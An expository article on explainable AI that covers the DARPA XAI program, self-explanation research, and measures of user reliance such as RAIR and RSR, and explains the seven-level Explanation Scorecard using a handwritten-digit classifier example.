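# Helping users understand AI decisions: explanation scorecards, cognitive tutorials and collaborative explanation

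## Why users need more than a machine-generated explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) research aims to make AI systems' outputs understandable to people. Most of it produces programs that compute an explanation, such as an image with the parts that affected its classification marked in colour. A smaller line of work, which grew out of a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) program, relies on things that people design or write: a scale for judging how well a system's explanations support its users, short tutorials on where a system goes wrong, and websites where users explain a system to one another. Both lines of work are meant to help users decide whether to follow each output of a machine-learning system.

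Suppose a clerk enters handwritten forms into a database with the help of an image classifier, a program that assigns each scanned digit to one of the classes from 0 to 9. The classifier is right nearly all the time, but it reads some zeros as sixes, mostly those with a tail at the top of the loop. The overall error rate doesn't help the clerk decide which digits to check. Knowing that the classifier has trouble with zeros is more useful but easy to misapply. The clerk might check the digits labeled 0, when this error appears only among those labeled 6. To use the classifier well, the clerk has to know which shapes cause the error and which output it affects.

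*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for prospective contractors of the DARPA program, listed six questions that users have about AI systems: why the system did something, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when they can trust it, and how to correct an error. The clerk mostly needs to know when the classifier fails, but the explanations software produces mostly concern why it gave a particular answer.

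### What software can explain

The best-known kind of machine-generated explanation is the heat map, which highlights the regions of an image that mattered for the output. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes one way to make it: the software covers each region in turn and marks it as critical if covering it substantially changes the classification. If a zero were misread as a six, the map might highlight its tail. The clerk would know where to look but would have to guess whether every tail has this effect, and the map for a genuine six might look much the same.

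Other programs list features, each weighted by its influence on the output. Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, regard such lists, like heat maps, as clues. They observe that a table of weights does little by itself to show how an object-recognition system works, but becomes useful alongside examples of the system's successes and failures. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the program would have read this digit as a 0 if it had no tail. That is closer to what the clerk needs because it identifies a change that would alter the answer, though it still covers only one digit.

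Researchers call an account of one particular output a local explanation, and an account of how the system behaves in general a global one. The difference may matter to users. Mueller and Veinott's review cites work by Lamia Alam (2020) in which local explanations raised people's immediate satisfaction with decisions, while global explanations affected their final judgments of how well they understood. But the two kinds overlap. Hoffman and colleagues point out that when people explain a complex system to each other, they use cases to illustrate how it works in general, and each case hints at those general workings. For example, a clerk who has seen ten misread zeros side by side has begun to form a global explanation.

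Researchers outside this group also doubt machine-generated explanations. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, in *What do algorithms explain?*, object to researchers' habit of crediting an algorithm with making a model "interpretable" and then assuming that interpretability will serve a goal such as trust. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, extend the doubt to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. When they had ChatGPT summarise one of their own papers, it invented authors and added a third dimension to a framework that had two, a mistake that one of the paper's authors almost missed. They argue that access to the model's internals would not have helped an ordinary user catch it, since knowing what activates a given artificial neuron doesn't help anyone do their homework better. They recommend explaining from outside the model instead, for instance by showing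 users what colleagues did with earlier recommendations.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes to replace after-the-fact explanations of opaque models with verification and certification, by qualified experts, of what a system can do. For the digit classifier, this would mean testing it on many zeros of different shapes. The results would be valuable, but someone would still have to put them in a form that the clerk could apply to the next doubtful six.

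### Trust, reliance and the user's mental model

A mental model is a user's working picture of how a system behaves, which the user relies on to predict what it will do. It need not resemble the system's mathematics. "The classifier may read a six with a thin tail and a wide loop as a zero" is a good mental model of part of the classifier's behavior, and the clerk can understand it without having heard of neural networks. Asking the clerk to predict how the classifier will read a new digit tests how good the mental model is. Gunning included this kind of prediction among the program's proposed measures of whether an explanation had worked.

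Trust is a user's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the user follows or overrides the system's output. Afroogh and colleagues draw a similar line between psychological confidence in a system and practical dependence on it. Trust and reliance don't always match. A clerk with four hundred forms to finish by five o'clock may distrust the classifier but still accept everything it produces, because checking takes time.

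An explanation can raise trust without helping the user, which is easy to miss when the system is usually right. If impressive heat maps lead the clerk to stop checking sixes, trust rises but the database gets worse. Following wrong outputs in this way is called over-reliance. Under-reliance means rejecting right outputs, as when the clerk finds one misread zero and from then on retypes every digit by hand. The aim is appropriate trust and appropriate reliance, which means trusting and following the system only where it is competent. Researchers call the process of moving users towards this state calibration. Mueller and colleagues therefore consider justified mistrust as good an outcome of an explanation as justified trust, since both help users know which work to hand over. Checking whether calibration has happened requires comparing the outputs that users followed with the outputs that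 were correct, because a questionnaire score cannot show this.

From the start, the DARPA program aimed for users to "appropriately trust" the systems, in the words of Gunning's briefing. Summaries of the program often drop the word "appropriately". Afroogh and colleagues, for example, describe trust as the program's central objective.

### Being given an explanation and working one out

Hoffman and colleagues recount that, early in the program, researchers pictured explanation as four steps: the system generates an explanation, the user receives it, the user understands it, and performance improves. This sequence was meant only to remind developers what to measure along the way. Hoffman and colleagues nevertheless criticise it as a "spoon feeding" model because it leaves out the effort a user must make to understand anything.

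In the clerk's case, nearly all the difficulty lies in the third step. A heat map arrives with a bright patch at the top of the digit. The clerk has to compare it with other maps, form a hunch about tails, look for zeros with tails that the classifier got right, and revise the hunch. This is self-explanation: the user's own effort to work out why a system does what it does. (In research on language models the same word often means an account that the model produces of its own output, which is a different thing.)

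The case for self-explanation rests on research into learning. In 1989 Michelene Chi and colleagues recorded eight college students as they studied worked examples in a physics text. The four who later solved problems best, with 82% correct, produced an average of 15.3 explanations per example; the other four averaged 46% correct and 2.8 explanations. These results did not show whether explaining caused the learning or whether able students simply explain more. *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) therefore tested the effect of prompting students to explain. Eighth-grade students read a passage of 101 sentences on the human circulatory system. Fourteen had to explain each sentence after reading it, while ten read the passage twice without prompts. From a test before the reading to one after it, the prompted group gained 32% and the unprompted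 group 22%. On the harder questions, which required inferring things the text left out, the gains were 22.6% and 12.5%.

The experiment was small, and the two groups did not study for the same length of time. The second reading was meant to equalise study time, but the prompted students spent an average of 2 hours 5 minutes on the text and the others 1 hour 6 minutes. The experimenters also asked the prompted students, at 22 places, what a part of the circulatory system was for, and some of the harder test questions depended on knowing this. The extra time and these questions may therefore account for part of the gain. *Eliciting explanations* (2016), an article on the limits of prompting, also points to a growing number of studies in which prompts improved some aspects of learning and impaired others.

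Using an AI system also differs from studying a school lesson. Chi's students were explaining a well-written textbook, so a student who went wrong could find the correction a few sentences later. The clerk has no such text and, after seeing three misread zeros, all written with a thick pen, might conclude that thick pens are the problem and go on believing it for months. Self-explanation depends on the material available. Hoffman and colleagues draw on decades of research on intelligent tutoring systems, which are programs that teach, to argue that a good tutor enables learners to compare cases and fit scattered knowledge into a general pattern. The clerk would therefore need to see zeros that the classifier misread next to similar ones that it read correctly.

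People are also poor judges of how much they have understood. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, and a later paper, *Understanding, fast and shallow*, sets out their procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding and rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) found the illusion in children too.

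Mueller and colleagues take this as a warning for XAI that more explanatory material may make people feel that a system is trustworthy without improving their understanding of it. The inference from zippers to software is plausible, and it is a reason to distrust any evaluation that only asks users whether an explanation was clear. Asking users to explain the system themselves might help, but the evidence for this is less clear. The illusion is usually taken to mean that trying to explain a thing exposes the gaps in one's knowledge of that thing. In the three preregistered studies of *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, however, people who tried to explain how a zipper works then reported knowing less about how snow forms. If explaining makes people more modest in general, it might make the clerk more cautious about every digit without showing that the sixes are the ones to check.

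### From the DARPA program to "non-algorithms"

DARPA launched its XAI program in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes eleven teams that developed explainable systems and another, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, that worked on the psychology of explanation. Clancey, a member of the psychology team, lists the other members as Robert Hoffman of that institute, Gary Klein of the research company MacroCognition and Shane Mueller of Michigan Technological University. Their task was to develop psychological models of explanation and present them to AI researchers. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a long literature review for DARPA, examines what makes an explanation good.

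Mueller and colleagues criticized current practice in 2021. A typical project, they wrote, began with an assertion about good explanations, such as that they should be simple, and ended with an algorithm that implemented it. Often nobody tested whether the result helped users do anything. Much of this work also ignored some forty years of research on the explanations that earlier AI systems gave people.

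Their alternative received its name the same year. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Non-algorithms for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used "non-algorithms" for methods, tools, interfaces and evaluations that help to develop or provide explanations, whether alone or together with algorithmic ones. The word is awkward, and it does not imply hostility to software: a heat map can appear in a tutorial. Three of their proposals have since received the most development:

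- The Explanation Scorecard, earlier called the Self-Explanation Scorecard, is an ordinal scale that rates how deeply a system's explanations support self-explanation.
- A cognitive tutorial is short training, written by people and sometimes built on one-page rule cards, that teaches how a system behaves, where it fails and at what boundaries its output changes.
- Collaborative explainable AI (CXAI), which Mamun, Hoffman and Mueller (2021), in *Collaborative Explainable AI*, present as a non-algorithmic approach, is a question-and-answer site on which users of a system write and share explanations of it.

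The Explanation Scorecard is for developers, who use it to rate the explanations a system already offers and consider what to add. Users may never see it. A high rating describes the support on offer but does not establish that anyone's decisions have improved. The tool is also easy to confuse with the scorecards banks use in lending. Unlike the Explanation Scorecard, which makes no predictions, a credit scorecard is a predictive model simple enough to work through by hand. It adds up points for things like income and payment history to decide whether an applicant gets credit.

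Tutorials and CXAI sites, by contrast, give material directly to users. The clerk might receive a page on zeros with tails, with examples of both outcomes, or might find a colleague's post about the same mistake. A person who has seen enough digits misclassified can write either one without access to the inside of the classifier, so their accuracy depends on what that person noticed.

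## Measuring whether users rely on a system when they should

Suppose the clerk who enters handwritten forms reads a colleague's note about zeros with tails. The clerk finds the note clear, feels more comfortable with the classifier and can now guess which digits it will misread. But the database improves only if the clerk also corrects more of the false sixes and leaves the genuine ones alone. Researchers have often measured one of these effects and drawn conclusions about another. Besides trust and reliance, three other measures need to be kept apart:

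- Satisfaction is how far users feel that they understand the system after an explanation.
- Prediction is how often they correctly anticipate the system's output.
- Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct when user and system work together.

Only reliance and joint accuracy show whether users follow the system when they should. Reliance is how often users follow the system's right and wrong outputs, and joint accuracy is how often the user and system together reach the right decision. A scorecard, tutorial or user forum helps if it leads users to follow fewer wrong outputs without rejecting so many right ones that their decisions get worse. The test has to use new cases, because users may have memorised the examples, and compare the users with similar people who went without the help, because users may improve with practice alone.

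### Questionnaires and prediction tasks

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) assembled instruments for evaluating explainable systems. They distinguish the goodness of an explanation, which independent researchers judge with a checklist, from the satisfaction of users who have worked with the system. Their Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight statements, which users rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). One statement is that the explanation has sufficient detail, and another is that it is useful to the user's goals.

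To check the scale's content, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting which statements were essential to measuring satisfaction. They dropped a ninth statement, about irrelevant details, because many people found it confusing. Eight volunteers from one research institute then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but, with so few people, did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid, but the bad explanations were sparse, digressive and partly incorrect, so the result shows at most that people recognise an explanation written to be poor. Fluent but misleading explanations would be a harder and more relevant test.

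Researchers still use the scale. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), for instance, combines it with a separate questionnaire on trust in automation. The scale's eighth statement, that the explanation lets users judge when to trust the system and when not to, comes closest to measuring appropriate trust. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), an updated version of the 2018 paper, omits this statement. Restoring it would not solve the problem, because users who are wrong about when to trust the system may well agree with it.

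For trust, Hoffman and colleagues recommend eight more statements, most of them adapted from earlier scales. Users rate how confident they are in the tool, how predictable and fast it is, how wary they are of it and whether it does better than a novice. Another statement is that they can count on it "to be correct all the time". Users who understand that a classifier is right four times out of five should disagree with that statement, so a tutorial that teaches where a system fails may lower the trust score while improving users' decisions. Hoffman and colleagues inferred the scale's reliability from its overlap with established scales instead of running a new test.

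They advise researchers to measure trust repeatedly during an experiment, because it changes with experience. In work by Lamia Alam (2020), which Mueller and colleagues describe, explanations affected people's trust in and satisfaction with a simulated diagnosis system only at critical points, when errors were occurring or the diagnosis was changing. A single questionnaire at the end could miss such an effect. *Measures for explainable AI* also criticises the metaphor of calibration for treating trust as a single state moving towards one ideal value. A user may trust a system for one task and mistrust it for another. This is a fair objection to a single trust score, but a weaker one to measures of reliance, because researchers can check each decision to follow or override an output against the correct answer.

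Hoffman and colleagues suggest testing what users understand with a prediction task. The user sees a case, predicts the system's output, rates their confidence and explains the prediction. The user's explanation matters because a clerk might predict a misreading correctly for a bad reason, such as the thickness of the pen. Researchers can also ask users to imagine situations where the system would fail, or to list what is right and wrong with a proposed explanation and compare their list with an expert's. A more laborious method is to break an expert's account into concepts and relations and count how many appear in the user's account.

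These methods can give conflicting results, so Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one. In one study they mention, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior. In another, people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited and even incorrect understanding of it. Hoffman and colleagues' own model of explanation assumes that satisfying explanations lead to good mental models, which in turn lead to appropriate trust and better performance. They treat each link as a hypothesis to test, which is a good reason not to substitute a satisfaction score for a measure of performance.

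### Counting the outputs that users follow

Two proportions describe reliance:

share of right outputs followed = right outputs that the user follows ÷ all right outputs

share of wrong outputs followed = wrong outputs that the user follows ÷ all wrong outputs

Under-reliance lowers the share of the system's correct outputs that users follow, and over-reliance raises the share of its wrong outputs that they follow. In an invented example, a system is right on 80 of 100 decisions, each with two possible answers. A user makes these decisions before some training and a comparable set afterwards.

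| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed | 76 of 80 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong outputs followed | 18 of 20 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All outputs followed | 94 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Joint accuracy | 78% | 86% |

Before training, the user gets 78 decisions right by following 76 right outputs and overriding 2 wrong ones. This is worse than the 80 that the user would have got by accepting everything. After training, the user follows 72 right outputs and overrides 14 wrong ones, which makes 86. The training costs four right outputs and saves the user from twelve wrong ones. (Because there are only two answers, overriding a wrong output always produces the right answer. A clerk who rejects a false 6 could still type an 8.)

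Overall reliance fell from 94 outputs to 78 after the training, but that alone doesn't show whether the user chose well which outputs to override or was simply put off the system. If the user had overridden 22 outputs at random, only about 62 of the 78 accepted outputs would have been right, and joint accuracy would have dropped to about 67%.

For decisions with two answers, a short formula connects the measures:

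joint accuracy = a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − W)

Here a is the system's accuracy, R is the share of right outputs followed and W is the share of wrong outputs followed. When the system is right 80% of the time, a fall of one percentage point in R does as much damage as a rise of four points in W. When it is right 99% of the time, the same fall does as much damage as a rise of 99 points in W. General warnings about a very accurate system are therefore likely to do harm unless users learn which outputs to doubt. The formula gives every mistake the same weight, which would be inappropriate in cancer screening, where missing a tumour usually does more harm than ordering an unnecessary second scan.

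### What users would have answered on their own

A user who reads a digit as a 7 and then sees that the classifier reads it the same way has followed the output without depending on it. To separate agreement from reliance, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer each question twice, once before seeing the system's advice and once after. They then count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice conflict. This gives two ratios:

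relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the user was wrong, received right advice and switched to it ÷ all cases in which the user was wrong and received right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the user was right, received wrong advice and kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the user was right and received wrong advice

Both range from 0 to 1. A low RAIR indicates under-reliance, and a low RSR indicates over-reliance.

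Suppose the user in the example would get 75 of the 100 decisions right alone: 60 of the 80 that the system gets right and 15 of the 20 that it gets wrong. Suppose also that training does not change these first answers and that the user never abandons an answer the system agrees with. Before training, the user switches to the system's right answer in 16 of the 20 cases where only the system is right, a RAIR of 0.80, and keeps their own right answer in only 2 of the 15 cases where only the user is right, an RSR of 0.13. After training, the user switches in 12 of the 20 cases, a RAIR of 0.60, and keeps their own answer in 14 of the 15, an RSR of 0.93.

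These figures make the downside of the training easier to see. The share of right outputs that users followed fell only from 95% to 90%, but most of those outputs confirmed what users already thought. When users needed correcting, they accepted right advice 60% of the time, down from 80%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses a simpler figure, the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the system's answer. In the example it would fall from 29 of 35 to 13 of 35. Like overall reliance, it does not distinguish good switches from bad ones.

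RAIR and RSR also have drawbacks. Only 35 of the 100 decisions in the example count towards them, so an experiment needs many cases or many people to estimate either measure precisely. Asking for a first answer may also change how people behave. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, mention an experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the system's recommendation. Participants who have to answer first may scrutinise advice more closely than a clerk in an ordinary office, who wouldn't type each digit before looking at the classifier's reading.

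Researchers also disagree on the vocabulary. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, shows that they give different names to the same events. When a user starts with a wrong answer, receives correct advice and adopts it, one scheme calls this "appropriate reliance", another "correct AI reliance" and a third "beneficial over-reliance". Readers comparing two experiments on "appropriate reliance" should therefore check what each one counted. The review also finds little research on whether the measures are valid across different fields of use.

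Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" only if the user and system together outperform both the user alone and the system alone. The user in the example meets this standard after training, since 86% exceeds both 75% and 80%. The standard is demanding, and a hospital might reasonably welcome an improvement that falls short of it. Hoffman and colleagues argue that such thresholds come from policy, not from the measurement itself. They note that a success rate below 90% might mean trouble for a surgeon who specialises in carpal tunnel syndrome, whereas a rate of 90% would seem extraordinary for a spinal surgeon.

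Some errors also leave little room for improving reliance. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a learnable pattern, from random ones, which don't. They argue that if all of a system's errors are random, people should always follow it when it does better than they do on average, and never when it does worse. This is slightly too strong, because a clerk who can read the form will catch a random misreading as easily as a systematic one. The argument holds when users can't check the answer independently, and in that case no tutorial on the system's mistakes could help them.

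### Predicting an output and knowing whether it is wrong

A user could understand the system well enough to predict all 100 of its outputs in the example and still not know which ones are correct. If this user follows every output, joint accuracy is 80%, the same as for someone who understands nothing about the system and accepts everything.

The gap between predicting a system's answer and knowing whether it is right is narrow for handwritten digits, because the clerk can usually read the digit on the form. It is wider for a task such as detecting fake hotel reviews. A user might learn that a classifier flags reviews full of superlatives and predict its answers almost perfectly, yet have no idea whether it is wrong about the review on the screen. To decide whether to accept the classifier's answer, the user needs either independent evidence or some knowledge of how often the classifier is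 right in similar cases.

A true statement about a system's errors can mislead a user who doesn't know how often a given output is wrong. Suppose a digit classifier reads every zero with a tail as a 6, and genuine sixes with the same kind of tail are nine times as common as those zeros. A clerk could predict each of these outputs correctly. But if the clerk overrode every 6 with a tail, nine out of ten of those corrections would introduce an error. The clerk needs to know how likely a 6 is to be wrong once it appears, which differs from how often the classifier misreads a zero. If the clerk can't see any other difference between the two shapes, it is best to accept the 6.

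Learning to predict an AI system's behavior may still help. Schemmer and colleagues associate this ability with better reliance, and describe a 2018 study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues of whether people can learn it. But better prediction may not lead to better reliance, because users in an ordinary job concentrate on the task and may ignore an explanation that they would study carefully in a test about the system.

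Buçinca and colleagues investigated this with a simulated AI system that judged from photographs whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given percentage, and was right 75% of the time. In the first experiment, participants saw 24 meals, learned the true fat content of each and predicted what the AI would decide. Predicting the AI's decision is a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the one that matters. Each participant saw two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of meals that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 200 people through an online labor market and kept 183 for the analysis.

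In the second experiment, participants judged the fat content themselves, using the AI's recommendation and the same two kinds of explanation. Comparison groups received a recommendation without an explanation, or no AI help. People making the decision themselves trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, whereas people predicting the AI had trusted and preferred the photographs. However, the decision-makers recognised the AI's errors better with the photographs, so a developer who chose the design these users trusted more would have picked the one that made errors harder to catch.

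The proxy task removed much of the difficulty of deciding when to rely on the AI. Participants already knew the true fat content, so they didn't have to work out whether the AI was right, and their instructions directed their attention to the AI. The study was limited to one simulated system and explanations that people could take in quickly. Prediction tests can still be useful for finding gaps in a mental model. Buçinca and colleagues also had participants think aloud in person while deciding, and suspect that this made participants put in more effort than usual. Users who are asked to explain their choices may therefore rely on a system more appropriately than they would when unobserved.

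Other evidence points to the same weakness in self-reports. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed its bias. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' stated reliance on an AI system with their actual decisions. Stated reliance correlated moderately with following the system's advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Even a strong correlation would not have shown whether participants followed the advice at the right times.

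### What machine-generated explanations do to reliance

An alternative to a tutorial or a user forum is to attach a machine-generated explanation to each output. By 2023 the results were mixed. Schemmer and colleagues tabulated ten comparisons, from five earlier studies, of how types of explanation affect appropriate reliance. The effect was positive in three, negative in three and absent in four. Wang and Yin (2021), for instance, found a benefit from showing which features influenced a particular output, but none from showing which features influenced the model's outputs overall, or from examples or counterfactuals.

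The table lists two results from Bansal and colleagues (2021). Explanations of which features influenced an output worsened reliance, whereas explanations adapted to the AI's confidence improved it. Schemmer and colleagues also list the study among those in which explanations led to "blind trust". The adapted explanations may have helped because they showed users when to doubt the system, which an explanation can't do if it makes every output look equally well supported.

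Schemmer and colleagues then ran an experiment with hotel reviews, half of them deceptive. Participants received advice from a standard text classifier with 86% accuracy. One group saw only the classifier's verdict. For the other, a program called LIME also highlighted the words that had influenced the classifier most and showed whether each had counted towards a verdict of genuine or deceptive. Each of the 199 people in the analysis judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with advice, and earned a bonus for every correct decision. The researchers chose the reviews so that the advice was right on eight and wrong on eight, to have enough wrong advice to study.

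The highlighted words raised RAIR from 29.59% to 38.87%, which was borderline significant (p = 0.05). RSR fell slightly, from 71.87% to 69.45%, which could easily have been chance. Average trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.4 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference. People with explanations gained 2.45 percentage points of accuracy from the advice, while those without lost 1.56 points. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations reduced under-reliance rather than making people follow all advice more often, which they say would have lowered RSR significantly. But the lack of a significant fall does not show that RSR held steady. The combined performance also did not meet their own standard for appropriate reliance.

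The low RAIR is striking given how accurate the classifier was outside the experiment. If its advice had been right 86% of the time in the experiment, and people's first answers right 55% of the time on every kind of review, the RAIR and RSR that Schemmer and colleagues measured would imply a joint accuracy of roughly 64% without explanations and 68% with them. Participants would have done far better by accepting all the advice, which would have made them right 86% of the time. Their caution is understandable, because they did not know the classifier's accuracy and received no feedback after two practice reviews. The highlighted words did little to make up for that missing information.

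Examples can increase reliance without making it more selective. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw only influential features (99% confidence interval for the difference: 0.3 to 32.9%). They also had a lower RSR than people who saw no explanations (95% confidence interval for the reduction: 1.0 to 24.6%). Both intervals are wide, so the effect sizes are uncertain. The results suggest that examples made people more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. Anyone who uses examples to teach people about a system should therefore check whether learners override more wrong outputs, as well as whether they find the examples helpful.

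Professional training doesn't necessarily protect users from over-reliance. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians began without assistance, then worked through four stages of ten images each with a system that was 81% accurate. The system first gave only a diagnosis, then added a probability for each diagnosis, then marked the suspected location of the tumour, and finally marked areas of high and low confidence. High confidence scores raised trust but caused over-reliance and reduced diagnostic accuracy. Low scores reduced trust and agreement with the system, and made the clinicians take longer.

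This result gives reason to doubt that confidence information will calibrate users by itself. A confidence score helps only if users respond to it in proportion to how informative it is. However, the experiment was small, and the clinicians completed the stages in a particular order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparisons. When they had assistance, they gave their own diagnosis only if they rated their agreement with the system's suggestion below 3 on a five-point scale. Their assisted responses therefore don't show what they would have concluded alone, so neither RAIR nor RSR can be calculated from them.

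Language models can now write explanations in ordinary prose, which is easier to read than a table of weights but doesn't necessarily describe how the system reached its advice. For one condition, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used ChatGPT to explain in fewer than 50 words why a review was genuine or why it was deceptive. When a prompt supplies the verdict in this way, the model may write a persuasive argument even when the verdict is wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research in which explanations supporting an AI's prediction caused over-reliance because people believed plausible text without checking its accuracy or logic.

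*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tests natural-language explanations in an experiment with four conditions. Participants received advice either as one combined recommendation or broken down by type of input, with or without an explanation. Explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the advice was combined and by 3.8 points when it was broken down.

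When the advice was wrong, however, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval allowed for either a modest improvement or a larger decline. The effect of explanations on following advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. If people follow slightly more advice of every kind and most of it is right, the overall score rises even though they are no better at spotting errors. Researchers can detect this by measuring the share of right advice followed and the share of wrong advice followed separately.

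*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in decision performance between people who received AI advice with explanations and people who received the advice alone. An average near zero can hide benefits in some settings and harm in others, as the mixed results above suggest, so a well-chosen explanation may still help. But developers cannot assume that adding an explanation will improve decisions.

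Some researchers have therefore tried to change when explanations appear. *Adjust for Trust* proposes showing supporting explanations only when the user's trust is low. The hypothesis is that explanations shown then will reduce under-reliance without adding as much over-reliance. Others try to change the user's behavior directly. According to *Does More Advice Help?*, forcing people to think before accepting advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, while attempts to teach people about AI have worked only for people with certain characteristics.

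## Rating a system with the Explanation Scorecard

The Explanation Scorecard helps developers decide what to offer users when heat maps don't help them catch errors. It sorts explanations into seven levels by how deeply they support self-explanation. The scale grew out of discussions with developers early in the DARPA program. *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems* (Klein, Hoffman and Mueller, 2021) proposed it partly to compare how different teams were supporting their users. The current version comes from *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, in which Hoffman and colleagues also tried it on 34 published systems.

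### The levels, applied to a digit classifier

If the clerk's digit classifier shows only its answer, it rates as null, and the clerk can only guess why the classifier read a digit as a 6. Level 1, surface features, covers anything that shows what the software responded to, such as a heat map or a list of weighted features. These displays give the clerk hunches but no way to choose between them.

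Level 2 covers successes, such as zeros and sixes that the classifier read correctly. Level 3 covers failures, such as zeros with tails that it read as sixes. Hoffman and colleagues rank failures higher because they can refute a hunch. A clerk who has seen only successes might conclude that the classifier reads every closed loop as a 0, and one misread zero would disprove this. Features and successes may also lead users to trust the system more than they should, whereas failures caution them. But the definition of failure is broad. It can include an example that the system merely gives a low probability of being correct, so a page of accurate but low-confidence readings could reach Level 3.

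Level 4, AI reasoning, covers decision rules and other explanations of how the system reaches its answers. The clerk might learn that the classifier answers 6 when it finds a stroke rising from a closed loop. For a neural network, such a rule often comes from a simpler model that imitates the network, and it may be only roughly true. Level 5, diagnosis of failures, explains why the system makes mistakes. The classifier mistakes a zero with a tail for a six because the tail resembles a six's rising stroke. A clerk who knows this can anticipate failures on shapes that weren't in the examples.

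At Level 6, exploration, the clerk can find out what would change the answer, for instance by erasing the tail on the screen to see whether the 6 becomes a 0. Counterfactuals written by the software also qualify, as do semifactuals, which describe changes that would make no difference ("even with a thinner tail, this would have been a 6"). One of the 34 systems, by Kenny and Keane, does this for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by pairing a digit with one variant that keeps the same classification and others that change it.

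Level 7, interactive adaptation, requires both the user and the software to learn. The clerk marks a 6 as a misread zero, or reports that a heat map didn't help, and the software uses this feedback to improve its readings and later explanations. Hoffman and colleagues see little difference at this level between an explainable system and an intelligent tutoring system. A good tutor needs a model of the task and of what the learner currently believes, so this level would take far more work to build than a page of misread zeros.

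Hoffman and colleagues expect users to draw somewhat more sophisticated inferences at higher levels, and to get more help in drawing them. The levels do not simply rank explanations by how long or how easy they are.

### Scoring a system

Raters assign a level to each kind of explanation a system offers, and the system's score is the highest of those levels. If the digit classifier comes with heat maps (Level 1), correctly read examples (Level 2) and a decision rule (Level 4), it scores 4. If the developers add misread zeros and show how these violate the rule, the score rises to 5.

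A system can reach a level without having the features of the levels below it. A classifier that only states "this would have been a 0 without the tail" scores 6, even though it never shows a failure or gives a rule. The scale is also ordinal, so the numbers give only the order of the levels. Level 6 does not provide twice the support of Level 3, and the step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 5 to 6. An average of several products' scores would therefore have no clear meaning.

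Scoring a system by the highest level it reaches is simple but hides what the system lacks. The classifier that offers only a counterfactual sentence would tie with one that also offered failures, a diagnosis and a screen for trying out changes, though the second would be much more useful to the clerk. Hoffman and colleagues had this problem with a tool for analysing self-driving cars, which explained why accidents had happened but scored 6 because it also let users change the inputs. Developers would do better to list every level a system reaches and use the single number only as a heading.

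The Scorecard helps a team choose a level early in the design and build towards it. The team working on the digit classifier might start with a question that heat maps don't answer, such as which sixes to check. Showing and diagnosing failures would address that question directly, while a system that adapts to feedback would be expensive and might not answer it for months. The team could collect misread zeros from its test data, group them by shape and display them next to similar digits that the classifier read correctly. This wouldn't require a new algorithm, and Hoffman and colleagues expect that simple changes to an interface will sometimes be enough to raise the level.

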